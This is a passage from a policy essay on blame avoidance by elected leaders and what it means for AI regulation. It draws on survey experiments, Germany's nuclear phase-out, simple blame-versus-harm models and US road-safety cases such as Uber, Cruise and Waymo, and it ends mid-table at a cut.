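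Achen and Bartels also describe two cases in which nobody explicitly blamed the president's party and voters did not punish it. One was the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Evidently the deaths were not enough to create blame. An AI catastrophe probably would create it, because the opposition would ask within hours why the government had allowed the system on the market.

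### Accepting the blame

Blame avoidance theory predicts that leaders will blame others after a disaster. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, tested whether this works. They ran survey experiments about real and invented crises on a nationally representative American panel and on people recruited online. They randomly assigned respondents to read that the executive had accepted responsibility, that the executive had blamed others, or neither. They then measured approval of the executive, willingness to vote for the executive and views of the executive's leadership.

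Miller and Reeves found that executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it. Deflecting blame either had no effect on support or reduced it. These results held after they accounted for the severity of the crisis and respondents' party. Accepting blame seems to have worked because it made the executive look like a better leader.

This doesn't affect the first part of the theory. Miller and Reeves still think that executives are better off without a crisis, so a leader has reason to prevent one. But it weakens the claim that fear of blame leads leaders to delegate. A president might hand the testing of AI models to a commission to have someone to blame after an attack, but blaming the commission would gain the president little.

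Accepting responsibility could change the president's choice in the earlier calculation. Before the warning shot, strict vetting by the White House carried a 0.60% risk of blame and a delegated rule carried 0.36%, so the president delegated. Suppose that a president who had vetted the models and accepted responsibility for a failure would lose only half as much support. The risk from vetting would fall to 0.30%, making it the safest of the three options. This assumes that a president who had delegated could not accept responsibility as convincingly.

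Leaders may deflect blame because they misjudge voters, which would fit the finding that politicians often use blame avoidance strategies where they may not need them. They may also be thinking of prosecutors, courts or rivals in their own party, who can use an admission of fault in ways that a survey respondent cannot. Respondents also react to a short description, whereas real voters hear an admission repeated in attack advertisements for months.

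The finding also makes the theory harder to test, because accepting blame can then count as blame avoidance, as strict rules, delegation and inaction already can.

### Germany after Fukushima

Angela Merkel's decision to close Germany's nuclear power plants is a good test of the theory, because the option that drew less blame seems to have done more harm. Merkel, a physicist by training, was chancellor and led the Christian Democrats, a centre-right party that had supported nuclear power. The main events took eight months:

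- *28 October 2010.* The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, votes to let the country's 17 reactors run for an average of 12 years longer than an earlier law allowed.
- *11 March 2011.* An earthquake and tsunami hit Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melt down over the next few days.
- *14 and 15 March.* Merkel suspends the extension for three months and announces that the seven oldest reactors will shut down during that time.
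- *27 March.* The state of Baden-Württemberg, which has four reactors, holds an election. The Christian Democrats lose power there after almost 58 years. The Greens, who had opposed nuclear power since their foundation, double their share of the vote to 24% and go on to lead a state government for the first time.
- *30 May.* Merkel's coalition agrees to close every reactor by the end of 2022.
- *30 June.* The Bundestag approves the plan by 513 votes to 79.

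*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) used hourly power plant data to estimate how much electricity each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The paper puts the cost to society at roughly €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. A 2019 working paper by the same economists had estimated $12 billion and about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out was worth its cost.

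Those deaths are an extreme case of diffuse harm. Coal smoke slightly raises many people's risk of heart and lung disease, and no doctor can say which patients would have lived if a reactor had stayed open. Families therefore could not trace a death to Merkel's decision, while a meltdown at a reactor whose life she had just extended would have been easy to blame on her.

There is also some direct evidence of motive. A few days before the state election, the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published minutes of a meeting between industry leaders and the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle. According to the minutes, Brüderle linked the suspension to the coming state elections and said that decisions under such pressure were not always rational. Brüderle said the minutes misreported him, and the industry federation that wrote them called the passage a mistake.

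Merkel gave a different reason. She told the Bundestag in June that Fukushima had changed her view of the remaining risk of nuclear power, because it had happened in a country as technologically advanced as Japan. That was a reasonable lesson, but Germany's Reactor Safety Commission had reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, although some older ones lacked proven protection against a plane crash. These findings could have justified closing a few reactors, but not obviously all of them.

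The wish to avoid blame is probably part of the explanation, though not all of it. Most Germans already opposed nuclear power, and a government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Merkel was returning to roughly that timetable after abandoning it for five months, which did her far less political damage than a wholly new policy would have. She may also have wanted credit for agreeing with the majority.

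Merkel's reversal on nuclear power did not protect her party in Baden-Württemberg. The state's premier, Stefan Mappus, had campaigned hard for longer reactor lives, and a sudden change of policy two weeks before the vote may have looked insincere. Voters were also angry about an expensive plan to rebuild Stuttgart's railway station. But the decision did keep opponents from using nuclear power against Merkel at the next national election, in 2013, which the Christian Democrats won easily. A leader who acts out of fear of blame may be protecting the next campaign rather than the current one.

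### When a machine does the harm

Nobody blames a storm for choosing its victims. An AI system can appear to choose, and it could therefore attract blame that would otherwise fall on a person. Research on automated drivers points both ways on whether people blame a machine more than a human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with British and American participants on a different case, in which someone loses money because an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one of the experiments, they varied how much the system decided for itself, and participants rated the blame on a scale from 0 to 100:

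| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

People blamed whoever had chosen the harmful method, but they did not treat humans and machines alike. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to hack the banks and the human did it, participants blamed the human more, 87 to 57.

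Another experiment added the company that built the system. In one version, the company learned from its own tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the malicious user's blame at 88, the company's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the other version, the company skipped the tests and the user asked only for money. Participants held the company about as responsible for causing the loss as the AI that carried out the theft. Adding the company lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's.

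Courts cannot make an AI system pay damages, so any blame people place on it must shift to someone else or disappear. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had deployed it. About 36% of them gave some of the fault to the AI. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of these cases, depending on how one counts, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim rather than the company.

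Neither study measured blame of the government. Participants could not say that a regulator should have tested the system or that a president should have kept it off the market. Carro and Lagnado mention that the authorities have a role in protecting minors from chatbots, but they did not ask participants to rate that role. This is a serious gap for the claim about elected executives, which depends on people looking beyond the user and the company and blaming the head of government for the harm.

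Participants judged the company about equally harshly whether it had ignored its tests or never run them. If they judged governments the same way, a president could not escape blame by refusing to vet models, and would do better to vet them and act on the results. But people expect a company to test its own product. They may not expect a government to vet models when no law requires it, at least until a first serious incident leads them to ask why there is no such law.

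## When does avoiding blame lead to different rules from reducing harm?

A governor who wants to avoid blame will often sign the same rule as one who wants to save lives. They disagree when some deaths anger the public more than others, or when the governor receives a larger share of the anger over some deaths than over others. They can also disagree about a rule that saves lives but makes the governor answerable for the deaths that remain. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much their choices can differ.

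### One attack or 200 scattered deaths

Suppose the governor who had to choose between preventing an AI-assisted attack on a water supply and reducing bad medical advice from chatbots faces different odds. The attack would kill 500 people, but this time it has only a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year. The chatbots' advice still kills 200 people a year unnoticed. The governor can afford only one of two measures, which cost the same. The first would halve the chance of the attack, and the second would prevent a tenth of the chatbot deaths.

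A harm minimiser multiplies probability by deaths. Halving the chance of the attack lowers its expected deaths from 5 a year to 2.5, so it saves 2.5 lives a year. The chatbot measure saves 20. A blame minimiser uses a different formula:

expected blame = *p* × *V* × *a*

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *V* is the strength of the public's reaction in arbitrary units, and *a* is the share of that reaction falling on the governor, from 0 to 1. Suppose the attack would cause a reaction of 100, with 0.8 of it falling on the governor, and each chatbot death causes a reaction of 0.01, with 0.1 of it falling on the governor.

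| Measure | Lives saved a year | Expected blame before | Expected blame after | Cut in blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the attack | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Prevent a tenth of chatbot deaths | 20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

An official who minimises blame would work on preventing the attack, which removes 20 times as much blame as working on chatbot deaths but saves an eighth as many lives. The official would make the same choice even if the alternative prevented all 200 chatbot deaths, because that would cut expected blame by only 0.2.

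Saving a life from the attack is worth 160 times as much to this governor as saving one from the chatbots, because the public reacts 20 times as strongly to a death in the attack and the governor takes eight times as large a share of the reaction. If *V* × *a* were the same for every death, the two kinds of governor would rank all measures in the same order.

The choice is hard to reverse by changing one number at a time:

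| Number that changes | Starting value | The blame minimiser switches to the chatbots if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the attack | 1% | below 0.05% |
| Public reaction to the attack | 100 | below 5 |
| Governor's share of blame for the attack | 0.8 | below 0.04 |
| Public reaction to each chatbot death | 0.01 | above 0.2 |
| Governor's share of blame for chatbot deaths | 0.1 | no possible value |

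If the public felt no special dread of the attack, its reaction to the 500 deaths would be 5, the same per death as for the chatbots. The governor would then be indifferent between the two measures, even though one saves eight times as many lives, because the difference in who gets the blame would cancel that advantage.

Two smaller changes could together make the chatbot measure equal to the other measure, though neither would be enough alone. If a newspaper connected the chatbot deaths to a decision by the governor, the governor's share of blame for them might rise to 0.8. The public's reaction to each death would then only have to rise from 0.01 to 0.025.

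The harm minimiser would also work on the attack first if its chance were above 8% a year, or if it could kill more than 4,000 people, because halving its probability would then save more than 20 lives a year. A leader who puts an AI catastrophe first may therefore have either motive, and only an estimate of the catastrophe's size and probability can help distinguish the two. The formula also fails for a catastrophe so large that nobody would be left to blame the governor.

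### A licence that saves lives and attracts blame

In the first example, the public already expected the governor to prevent the attack. Suppose instead that the state has no role in approving AI systems, so the governor would take only 0.2 of the blame. Requiring companies to get a licence from the state before selling a system would halve the chance of the attack. But if an attack happened anyway, the governor's office would have approved the system the attackers used, so the governor's share of the blame would rise to 0.8.

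| Option | Yearly chance of attack | Governor's share of blame | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 1.0% | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Licence from the governor's office | 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Licence from an expert panel | 0.5% | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Licence from an expert panel that blames the governor | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Licensing by the governor's office would save 2.5 lives a year but double the governor's expected blame, so a governor who wants to minimise blame would refuse it. A licence lowers expected blame only if it cuts the probability of an attack by a larger factor than it raises the governor's share of the blame. Here the share rises fourfold, so the licence would have to push the probability below 0.25%. The governor would also accept a licence that only halved the probability if the public would already put more than 0.4 of the blame on the governor without one.

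The strength of the public's reaction doesn't affect this comparison, because a more frightening attack raises the blame in the same proportion with or without a licence. Fear of AI therefore does not by itself make the governor willing to license it. The strength of the reaction matters once the licence also does the governor a fixed amount of political damage. Suppose the governor would take 0.5 of the blame even without a licence, and complaints from AI companies about the licence would do 0.15 of damage. If the reaction to an attack would be 100, the licence cuts expected blame by only 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, so the governor refuses it. The governor accepts it if the reaction would be above 150, because the cut in blame is then larger than 0.15.

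Handing the licence to experts keeps the governor's share of the blame low, which makes it attractive. But *Bespoke scapegoats* (2023), a paper on scientific advisers in the Covid-19 pandemic, describes how the experts may "bite back" by returning the blame to the politicians, or other experts may contest their advice, so that everyone shares the blame. In the table, the panel is the safest option for the governor unless its members bite back, in which case having no licence at all is safer. The same paper discusses "fuzzy governance", in which several levels of government share a task and a national government can easily blame the lower ones. A president could shift blame this way by leaving AI to the states.

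A leader's own promises can also increase the blame. Chipman (2016), in *Political Machinations*, describes experiments in which Neil Malhotra and Yotam Margalit found that voters judge politicians harshly when the politicians seemed to control an outcome that fell short of expectations. A governor who licenses AI systems and calls them safe seems to control the outcome and raises expectations about it.

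The same motive makes a governor slow to grant a licence that a predecessor created. In the earlier example, a medical AI system saves 1,000 lives a year and causes 20 traceable deaths. Suppose the public and the governor's critics would blame the governor for each of those 20 deaths as much as for a death in the attack, and for each of the 1,000 deaths that refusal fails to prevent as much as for a chatbot death. Approval then carries an expected blame of 3.2, and refusal only 1. The governor refuses, and would approve only if the system caused six or fewer traceable deaths.

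### Prevention that looks like waste

The model so far leaves out the possibility that voters will punish a leader for an expensive precaution against a danger that turns out not to have existed. *To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) includes it. In that paper's model, an incumbent who does nothing loses office if the disaster strikes, while one who pays to prevent it loses office only if the danger was never real and voters find that out.

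Voters do not always find out whether a precaution was needed. If a floodgate lets a little harmless water through, they can see that there was a flood, but if it holds everything back, they may never know whether they needed it. Let *r* be the chance that voters learn the truth after the incumbent has acted. An incumbent who does nothing loses the election with probability *p*, the chance of the disaster, while one who acts loses with probability (1 − *p*) × *r*. The incumbent therefore acts when *p* is greater than *r* / (1 + *r*).

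| Chance that voters learn whether prevention was needed | The incumbent acts if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% |

Suppose prevention is worth its cost whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If voters always learn whether the disaster would have happened without prevention, an incumbent who knows that the chance is 40% does nothing. If they never learn this, an incumbent who knows that the chance is 1 in 1,000 acts anyway. So fear of blame can lead to far too little prevention or too much, depending on whether voters would find out about a false alarm. When a government blocks the release of an AI model, voters may never learn whether it was dangerous, which makes blocking it politically safe. That changes if a foreign company releases a similar model and nothing goes wrong.

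Fishman and Klunover also considered more sophisticated voters, who ask whether a decision shows that the incumbent is competent. A competent incumbent knows the true chance of disaster, while an incompetent one knows only the average and so always makes the same choice. If competent leaders varied their choice with the evidence, that fixed choice would look like a sign of incompetence, and nobody would want to make it. Every leader therefore does the same thing regardless of what they know, so a president with secret test results on an AI model would ignore them. Voters who look only at outcomes get better decisions. Fishman and Klunover's model has a single voter and two possible actions, and its findings may change if voters are hostile to prevention from the start.

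*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) assumes that the public sees outcomes but not what a policymaker did or how able the policymaker is. In this model, if a crisis is rare enough, the policymaker neglects prevention even when the crisis could be catastrophic, and works on things that make people better off in years without one. The governor can behave the same way. If the attack had a 1 in 3,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, halving that chance would save about 167 lives a year on average. But if the public's reaction stayed at 100, halving the chance would cut expected blame by only 0.013, and the governor would work on the chatbots.

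Voters can also have reason to distrust a leader who spends heavily on prevention. In Gailmard and Patty's model in *Preventing Prevention* (2019), politicians know their own motives but voters don't. Fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more. Strict AI rules could lose votes for a similar reason if voters suspected that a president restricted new models to protect established companies.

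Disaster prevention may be better politics than is often assumed. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) reports surveys in which a solid majority of Americans supported preventing natural and public health disasters. Their support held when they heard opposing arguments, and they would accept less disaster relief, higher taxes or cuts to other programmes to pay for it. Election results suggested that they vote accordingly, which conflicts with Healy and Malhotra's finding that preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

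In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, one of the researchers, says officials are wrong to expect punishment for spending on disaster prevention, provided that the spending is not wasteful, both parties back it, and officials explain that it prevents terrible losses. A rule that delays popular AI products may not meet these conditions.

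### What voters can see before an election

Visible precautions protect a leader from blame better than hidden ones, even when the hidden ones prevent more harm. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government that divides its resources between measures voters can see, each aimed at one kind of attack, such as airport screening, and general measures they cannot see, such as infiltrating terrorist groups. In the model, a government that wants to be re-elected spends more on visible measures than is best for public safety.

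Avoiding blame can lead to different rules from reducing harm partly because terrorists can switch methods. Suppose they have five equally effective methods. If the government blocks one completely, they use another and just as many people die. If it spends the same money on detective work that stops a fifth of all plots, a fifth fewer people die, but voters don't see the work. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, the problem is worst when terrorists have many methods and when leaders care less about terrorism than voters do. An AI equivalent would be to hold public safety tests of the most famous chatbots while attackers turned to a model they could download and run themselves.

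The timing of elections also matters. In 2001, Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Ken Shotts published a model of an executive who believes that a popular policy is bad for the public. The executive can follow public opinion, which they call pandering, or choose the better policy and hope that voters come to see its merits. As Chipman explains, newly elected leaders have time for that to happen, so doing the right thing can help them win. Close to an election, voters are unlikely to see the effects in time, so leaders are more tempted to pander. The temptation is strongest in a tight race, because a leader who is far ahead can make an unpopular decision and still expect to win, while one who is far behind may gamble on it.

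Pandering and blame avoidance can lead to opposite decisions about AI. If the public does not care about a danger but would be furious after a disaster, a panderer ignores the danger, while a leader who anticipates blame may act on it. Opinion polls taken before a decision can help distinguish the two motives. Strict rules that the public had not asked for are poor evidence of pandering, but they could come from a fear of later blame.

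### Predictions that can fail

The same calculation can lead officials to neglect a risk before a disaster and rush to act after it. Suppose the governor thinks the attack has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance and expects to take 0.2 of the blame. Halving the chance would cut expected blame by 0.01, less than the 0.02 from the chatbot measure, so the governor does nothing to prevent the attack. Then a warning shot raises the estimated chance to 1 in 100 and the governor's expected share of the blame to 0.8. Halving the chance now cuts expected blame by 0.4, 40 times as much as before. It would save only ten times as many lives, 2.5 a year instead of 0.25, and a harm minimiser would still choose the chatbot measure.

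The theory makes five predictions about elected executives. Testing them takes an estimate of the harm from each option as well as of the blame:

1. *Neglect before an event.* Executives leave a rare danger alone, or refuse responsibility for it, until something visible happens, even if experts have proposed a cheap way to reduce it. Strict and costly rules that an executive adopted before any incident, and without public pressure, would count against this.
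2. *Haste after an event.* Executives act within weeks or months of a frightening incident, and they do more than the new information justifies. If they are also pandering, the haste should be greatest in a close race near an election. The prediction fails if they respond just as quickly to equally informative studies that get no headlines, or if vivid disasters that people blame on them regularly lead to no new rules.
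3. *Preference for visible measures.* Among measures that cost the same, executives choose the ones voters can see, even when hidden ones would prevent more harm. Steady spending on unannounced testing or inspection, at the expense of something more visible, would be evidence against it. If the most visible measure is also the most effective, the choice is no evidence either way.
4. *Reluctance to approve.* Officials who must give permission ask for more proof than a harm minimiser would, because the deaths that delay causes are hard to trace. Early approval of products with a known risk of traceable deaths would count against this, and so would executives who press agencies to hurry. The exception is a product that an organised group of patients is waiting for. They can trace the harm from delay to the official, so fear of blame would then favour speed.
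5. *Neglect of diffuse harm.* Executives act on scattered deaths only after a lawsuit, an investigation or a campaign has connected them. The prediction fails if executives regularly act on statistics alone, with no named victims and no campaign, while more dramatic dangers compete for their attention.

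## What do rules for cars and self-driving vehicles show?

Crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people on American roads in 2025, or about 100 a day. That is 6.7% fewer than in 2024, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. The report comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts deaths in the first half of 2026 at 16,750, down from 17,175 in the first half of 2025.

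Most of these crashes kill one or two people and make only the local news, so road deaths are a clear case of diffuse harm. If blame drives regulation, we would expect officials to neglect these deaths unless someone has tied a group of them to a particular product or decision.

### From standards to recalls

Congress voted unanimously in 1966 to create the regulator that became NHTSA. It was meant to set safety standards for every new car and push manufacturers to adopt technology they would not have chosen. Congress added the power to recall defective cars almost as an afterthought. But by the mid-1980s, NHTSA had almost stopped issuing important standards and was mainly pursuing defects, as Mashaw and Harfst (2017) describe in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. Manufacturers recalled 162 million vehicles and items of equipment in the agency's first two decades and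 641 million in the next three.

Trading standards for recalls was probably bad for safety. In a survey of crashes published in 2008, the vehicle's condition accounted for only 2.4% of crashes, and some of those cars were old or badly maintained. Mashaw and Harfst put the cost of recalls at roughly $4 billion a year and found almost no evidence of what recalls achieve. One study estimated that a recall cuts accidents in the affected model by about 10%, but critics doubt that it allowed for other causes. NHTSA credited technologies linked to its standards with saving 22,999 lives in 2002. Seven standards from the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5% of those lives, although manufacturers had begun fitting the equipment before the standards required it.

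Blame could explain the change. A recall involves a known defect, a company to hold responsible and often identifiable victims, but nobody can identify the people who died because the agency never wrote a standard.

Court rulings may also explain why NHTSA moved from setting standards to ordering recalls. Judges decided ten cases about its standards between 1968 and 1978, and NHTSA lost six. Manufacturers could sue before anyone had tried to comply with a standard, and judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practical, which could hardly exist before cars had it. Judges made recalls easy by requiring NHTSA to show only that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. The agency did not have to know why they had failed or show that anyone had been hurt. Even an agency that cared only about saving lives might therefore have moved to recalls, where it was more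 likely to win in court.

The timing suggests that both explanations are partly right. The court defeats came early and fit the retreat from ambitious standards, but fear of blame explains the later growth in recalls better than the courts do. Between 1986 and 2015 only seven lawsuits challenged NHTSA's rules, none of them from a major manufacturer, yet recalls kept growing, to an average of 29.4 million vehicles a year from 2011 to 2015. Congress strengthened the recall powers in 2000, 2012 and 2015, and held angry hearings whenever a company or the agency had been slow to act on a defect. Companies learned to announce recalls early, before anyone could accuse them of a cover-up.

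Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes that this shift happened. Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that recalls had not risen after NHTSA's defeats in court and that the agency had continued to issue many rules. The number of final rule documents did fall, from 49 a year in the agency's first decade to 19 a year in its second. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules doesn't show how little the later ones demanded. All eight major rules from 2003 to 2013 largely required technology that manufacturers were already fitting, had promised to fit or could easily add.

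Two episodes show the pressure of blame more directly. Many cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated this, and many complained to Congress. Supporters estimated that the device might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it.

In 1991 Congress ordered airbags for both front seats. By the 1997 hearings, NHTSA had linked airbags to 52 deaths, 32 of them infants and children, including a one-year-old girl in Idaho. "Is this regulation killing children? Yes," said Idaho senator Dirk Kempthorne. The agency eventually counted 158 people killed by airbags up to 2000, but it estimated that airbags saved 2,473 lives in 2002 alone. Members of Congress shifted the blame to the agency for a rule that Congress itself had demanded. These were legislators and an appointed agency, so the episode does not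 show how a president would behave.

### The reversing camera

Cameron Gulbransen was two when his father, who could not see him, reversed a car over him. His father and other bereaved parents campaigned for a rule to give drivers a better view behind them. One television report placed 17 children in the blind spot of a sport utility vehicle. NHTSA's head, Jeffrey Runge, told Congress in 2005 that the costs would be hard to justify, but Congress passed an act named after Cameron. It became law in 2008 and gave the agency until 2011 to issue a rule.

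The estimates in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) support Runge's warning:

| Item | NHTSA's estimate |
|---|---|
| Deaths a year when cars and light trucks reverse over people | 210 |
| Lives saved a year once every vehicle has a camera, around 2054 | 58 to 69 |
| Lives saved a year by the rule itself | 13 to 15 |
| Injuries prevented a year by the rule itself | 1,125 to 1,332 |
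| Annual cost of the rule | $546 million to $620 million |
| Value of its annual benefits | $265 million to $396 million |
| Net cost per equivalent life saved | $15.9 million to $26.3 million |

The rule saves so few lives because NHTSA expected 73% of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 without it. An "equivalent life" also counts injuries, as fractions of a death. The agency valued a life at $6.1 million at the time. Spending the same money on measures that cost that much per life would have saved 2.6 to 4.3 times as many lives.

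The calculation is open to two objections. First, manufacturers may have fitted cameras partly because they knew a rule was coming, so the act could account for some of that 73%. Costs still exceeded benefits when NHTSA tried a lower figure of 59%. Second, the agency argued that money cannot capture what it means for parents to kill their own child, and someone who wanted to minimise harm would count that suffering too. The rule would break even if its benefits were worth between 1.4 and 2.1 times NHTSA's figure, which is not absurd.

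The agency missed the 2011 deadline and postponed the rule several times. It set a new date of January 2015 so it could gather more data on costs and benefits, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported. Safety groups and Cameron's father sued in September 2013. The government issued the rule on 31 March 2014, one day before a court was due to hear the case, according to Public Citizen's *Government Finally Issues Rear Visibility Safety Rule for Vehicles* (2014). Public Citizen had campaigned for the rule. Every new vehicle had to comply by May 2018.

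The U.S. Department of Transportation said it had taken the time to get the policy right and make it flexible. The delay made the rule cheaper. A built-in camera was standard or optional on 5% of cars in 2005 and on 85% by 2014. But in the meantime, manufacturers sold millions of vehicles without one.

Congress behaved as the theory predicts, since it acted on scattered deaths once a campaign had tied them to an identifiable victim. The White House behaved differently. Despite a child's death, grieving parents and a legal deadline, President Barack Obama's administration took three extra years to issue a rule that failed its cost-benefit test. This looks more like officials weighing expected harm than officials afraid of blame. But a quiet delay is hard for voters to notice, and the administration acted just before it would have had to defend the delay in court.

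### Uber in Arizona

In 2015 Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, issued an executive order that made the state a test site for self-driving cars. When Uber arrived in 2016, he welcomed it "with open arms and wide open roads" (Gizmodo, 2018). He also set up an oversight committee, which met only twice. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the state collected no safety information from the companies, although Uber's cars had already been in other crashes in Tempe. In early March 2018 Ducey went further and allowed cars with nobody behind the wheel.

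On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe at night. Eight days later, Governor Ducey suspended Uber's tests in a public letter, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put safety first. About half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars were in Arizona, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*. But Uber had already stopped testing in every city (Fortune, 2018), so the order had little immediate effect on safety.

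This is the clearest case on the roads of an elected executive reacting to a single death, and it fits the predictions of neglect before an event and haste after one. The letter also blamed Uber for the failure and did not mention that the state had asked the company for no information. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the federal government, later named the car's human operator, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause, and criticised Uber's safety culture. It also listed the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor, according to AZPM's *Safety Agency Says Distracted Driver Caused Fatal Uber Autonomous Test Vehicle Crash*.

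A governor who cared only about expected harm might also have suspended Uber, because the police video raised doubts about whether its cars could detect a pedestrian. The NTSB's findings supported those doubts. Ducey suspended only Uber and let other companies continue testing in Arizona, whereas a governor panicking about the technology would have stopped them too. Ducey's failure to collect safety information before the crash is stronger evidence of blame avoidance than the suspension, because requiring crash reports would have cost the state very little.

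### Cruise in California

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath.

On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said in its order that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury, and that Cruise had failed to disclose it at a meeting the day after the crash. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to the public (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Within days Cruise grounded its whole driverless fleet (Hull and Welch, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, 2023).

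An appointed agency made this decision, and the governor, Gavin Newsom, did not sign it. Responsibility was already divided, because the California Public Utilities Commission had approved the expansion of robotaxis in San Francisco that August. The city had asked the commission to set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

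Public anger probably made the DMV quicker to act. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* describes growing opposition and several recent crashes. But the order left Cruise's rival Waymo on the road, and Cruise's alleged concealment is a good reason to treat the two companies differently. A regulator that relies on companies to report their own crashes cannot estimate the danger from a company that leaves out information. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of blame avoidance, even though it followed a vivid injury.

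### Robotaxis and human drivers

The case for letting robotaxis stay on the road depends on how their safety compares with that of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death, than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Waymo employees wrote it. Waymo's own figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, show a 91% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer claims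 for injury.

None of this settles whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths, because deaths are rare per mile. In the first half of 2026, the US had 1.02 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce about 1.3 deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. A fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death before its operator could be 95% sure that its death rate was below average.

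A politician who followed the injury data would welcome robotaxis, and some have. Daniel Lurie, the mayor of San Francisco, opened the city's main street, Market Street, to Waymo in 2025. In October that year, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a popular shop cat. Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's legislature, responded by proposing to let voters in each county decide whether to allow robotaxis. KitKat is an extreme case of an identified victim, and the reaction again came from a legislator rather than the executive.

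New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Taxi drivers and their unions opposed it, and Hochul faced an election in November. The losses would have been concentrated on drivers, who would have known whom to blame, while the people safer cars might save could not know who they were. This was blame avoidance as Weaver describes it, but it had more to do with jobs than with crashes.

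Federal regulators have stuck to recalls. Late in 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some drove past stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation within days. Waymo itself had reported the crash to the agency, and California, which had suspended Cruise, did not suspend Waymo.

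### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, compared releasing automated vehicles to the public when they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They simulated hundreds of futures, which differed in how quickly people adopted the vehicles and how quickly the technology improved. Over about three decades, early release saved more lives than waiting, and in many of the futures the difference was more than half a million.

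A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose human drivers would kill 36,000 people a year. Once the government allows automated vehicles, their share of all driving grows by 2 percentage points a year. They are 10% safer than human drivers in year 1 and improve steadily until they are 90% safer in year 11, whether or not they are on the road.

| Policy | Lives saved in years 1–10 | Lives saved in years 11–20 | Total |
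|---|---|---|---|
| Release in year 1 | 23,000 | 100,400 | 123,400 |
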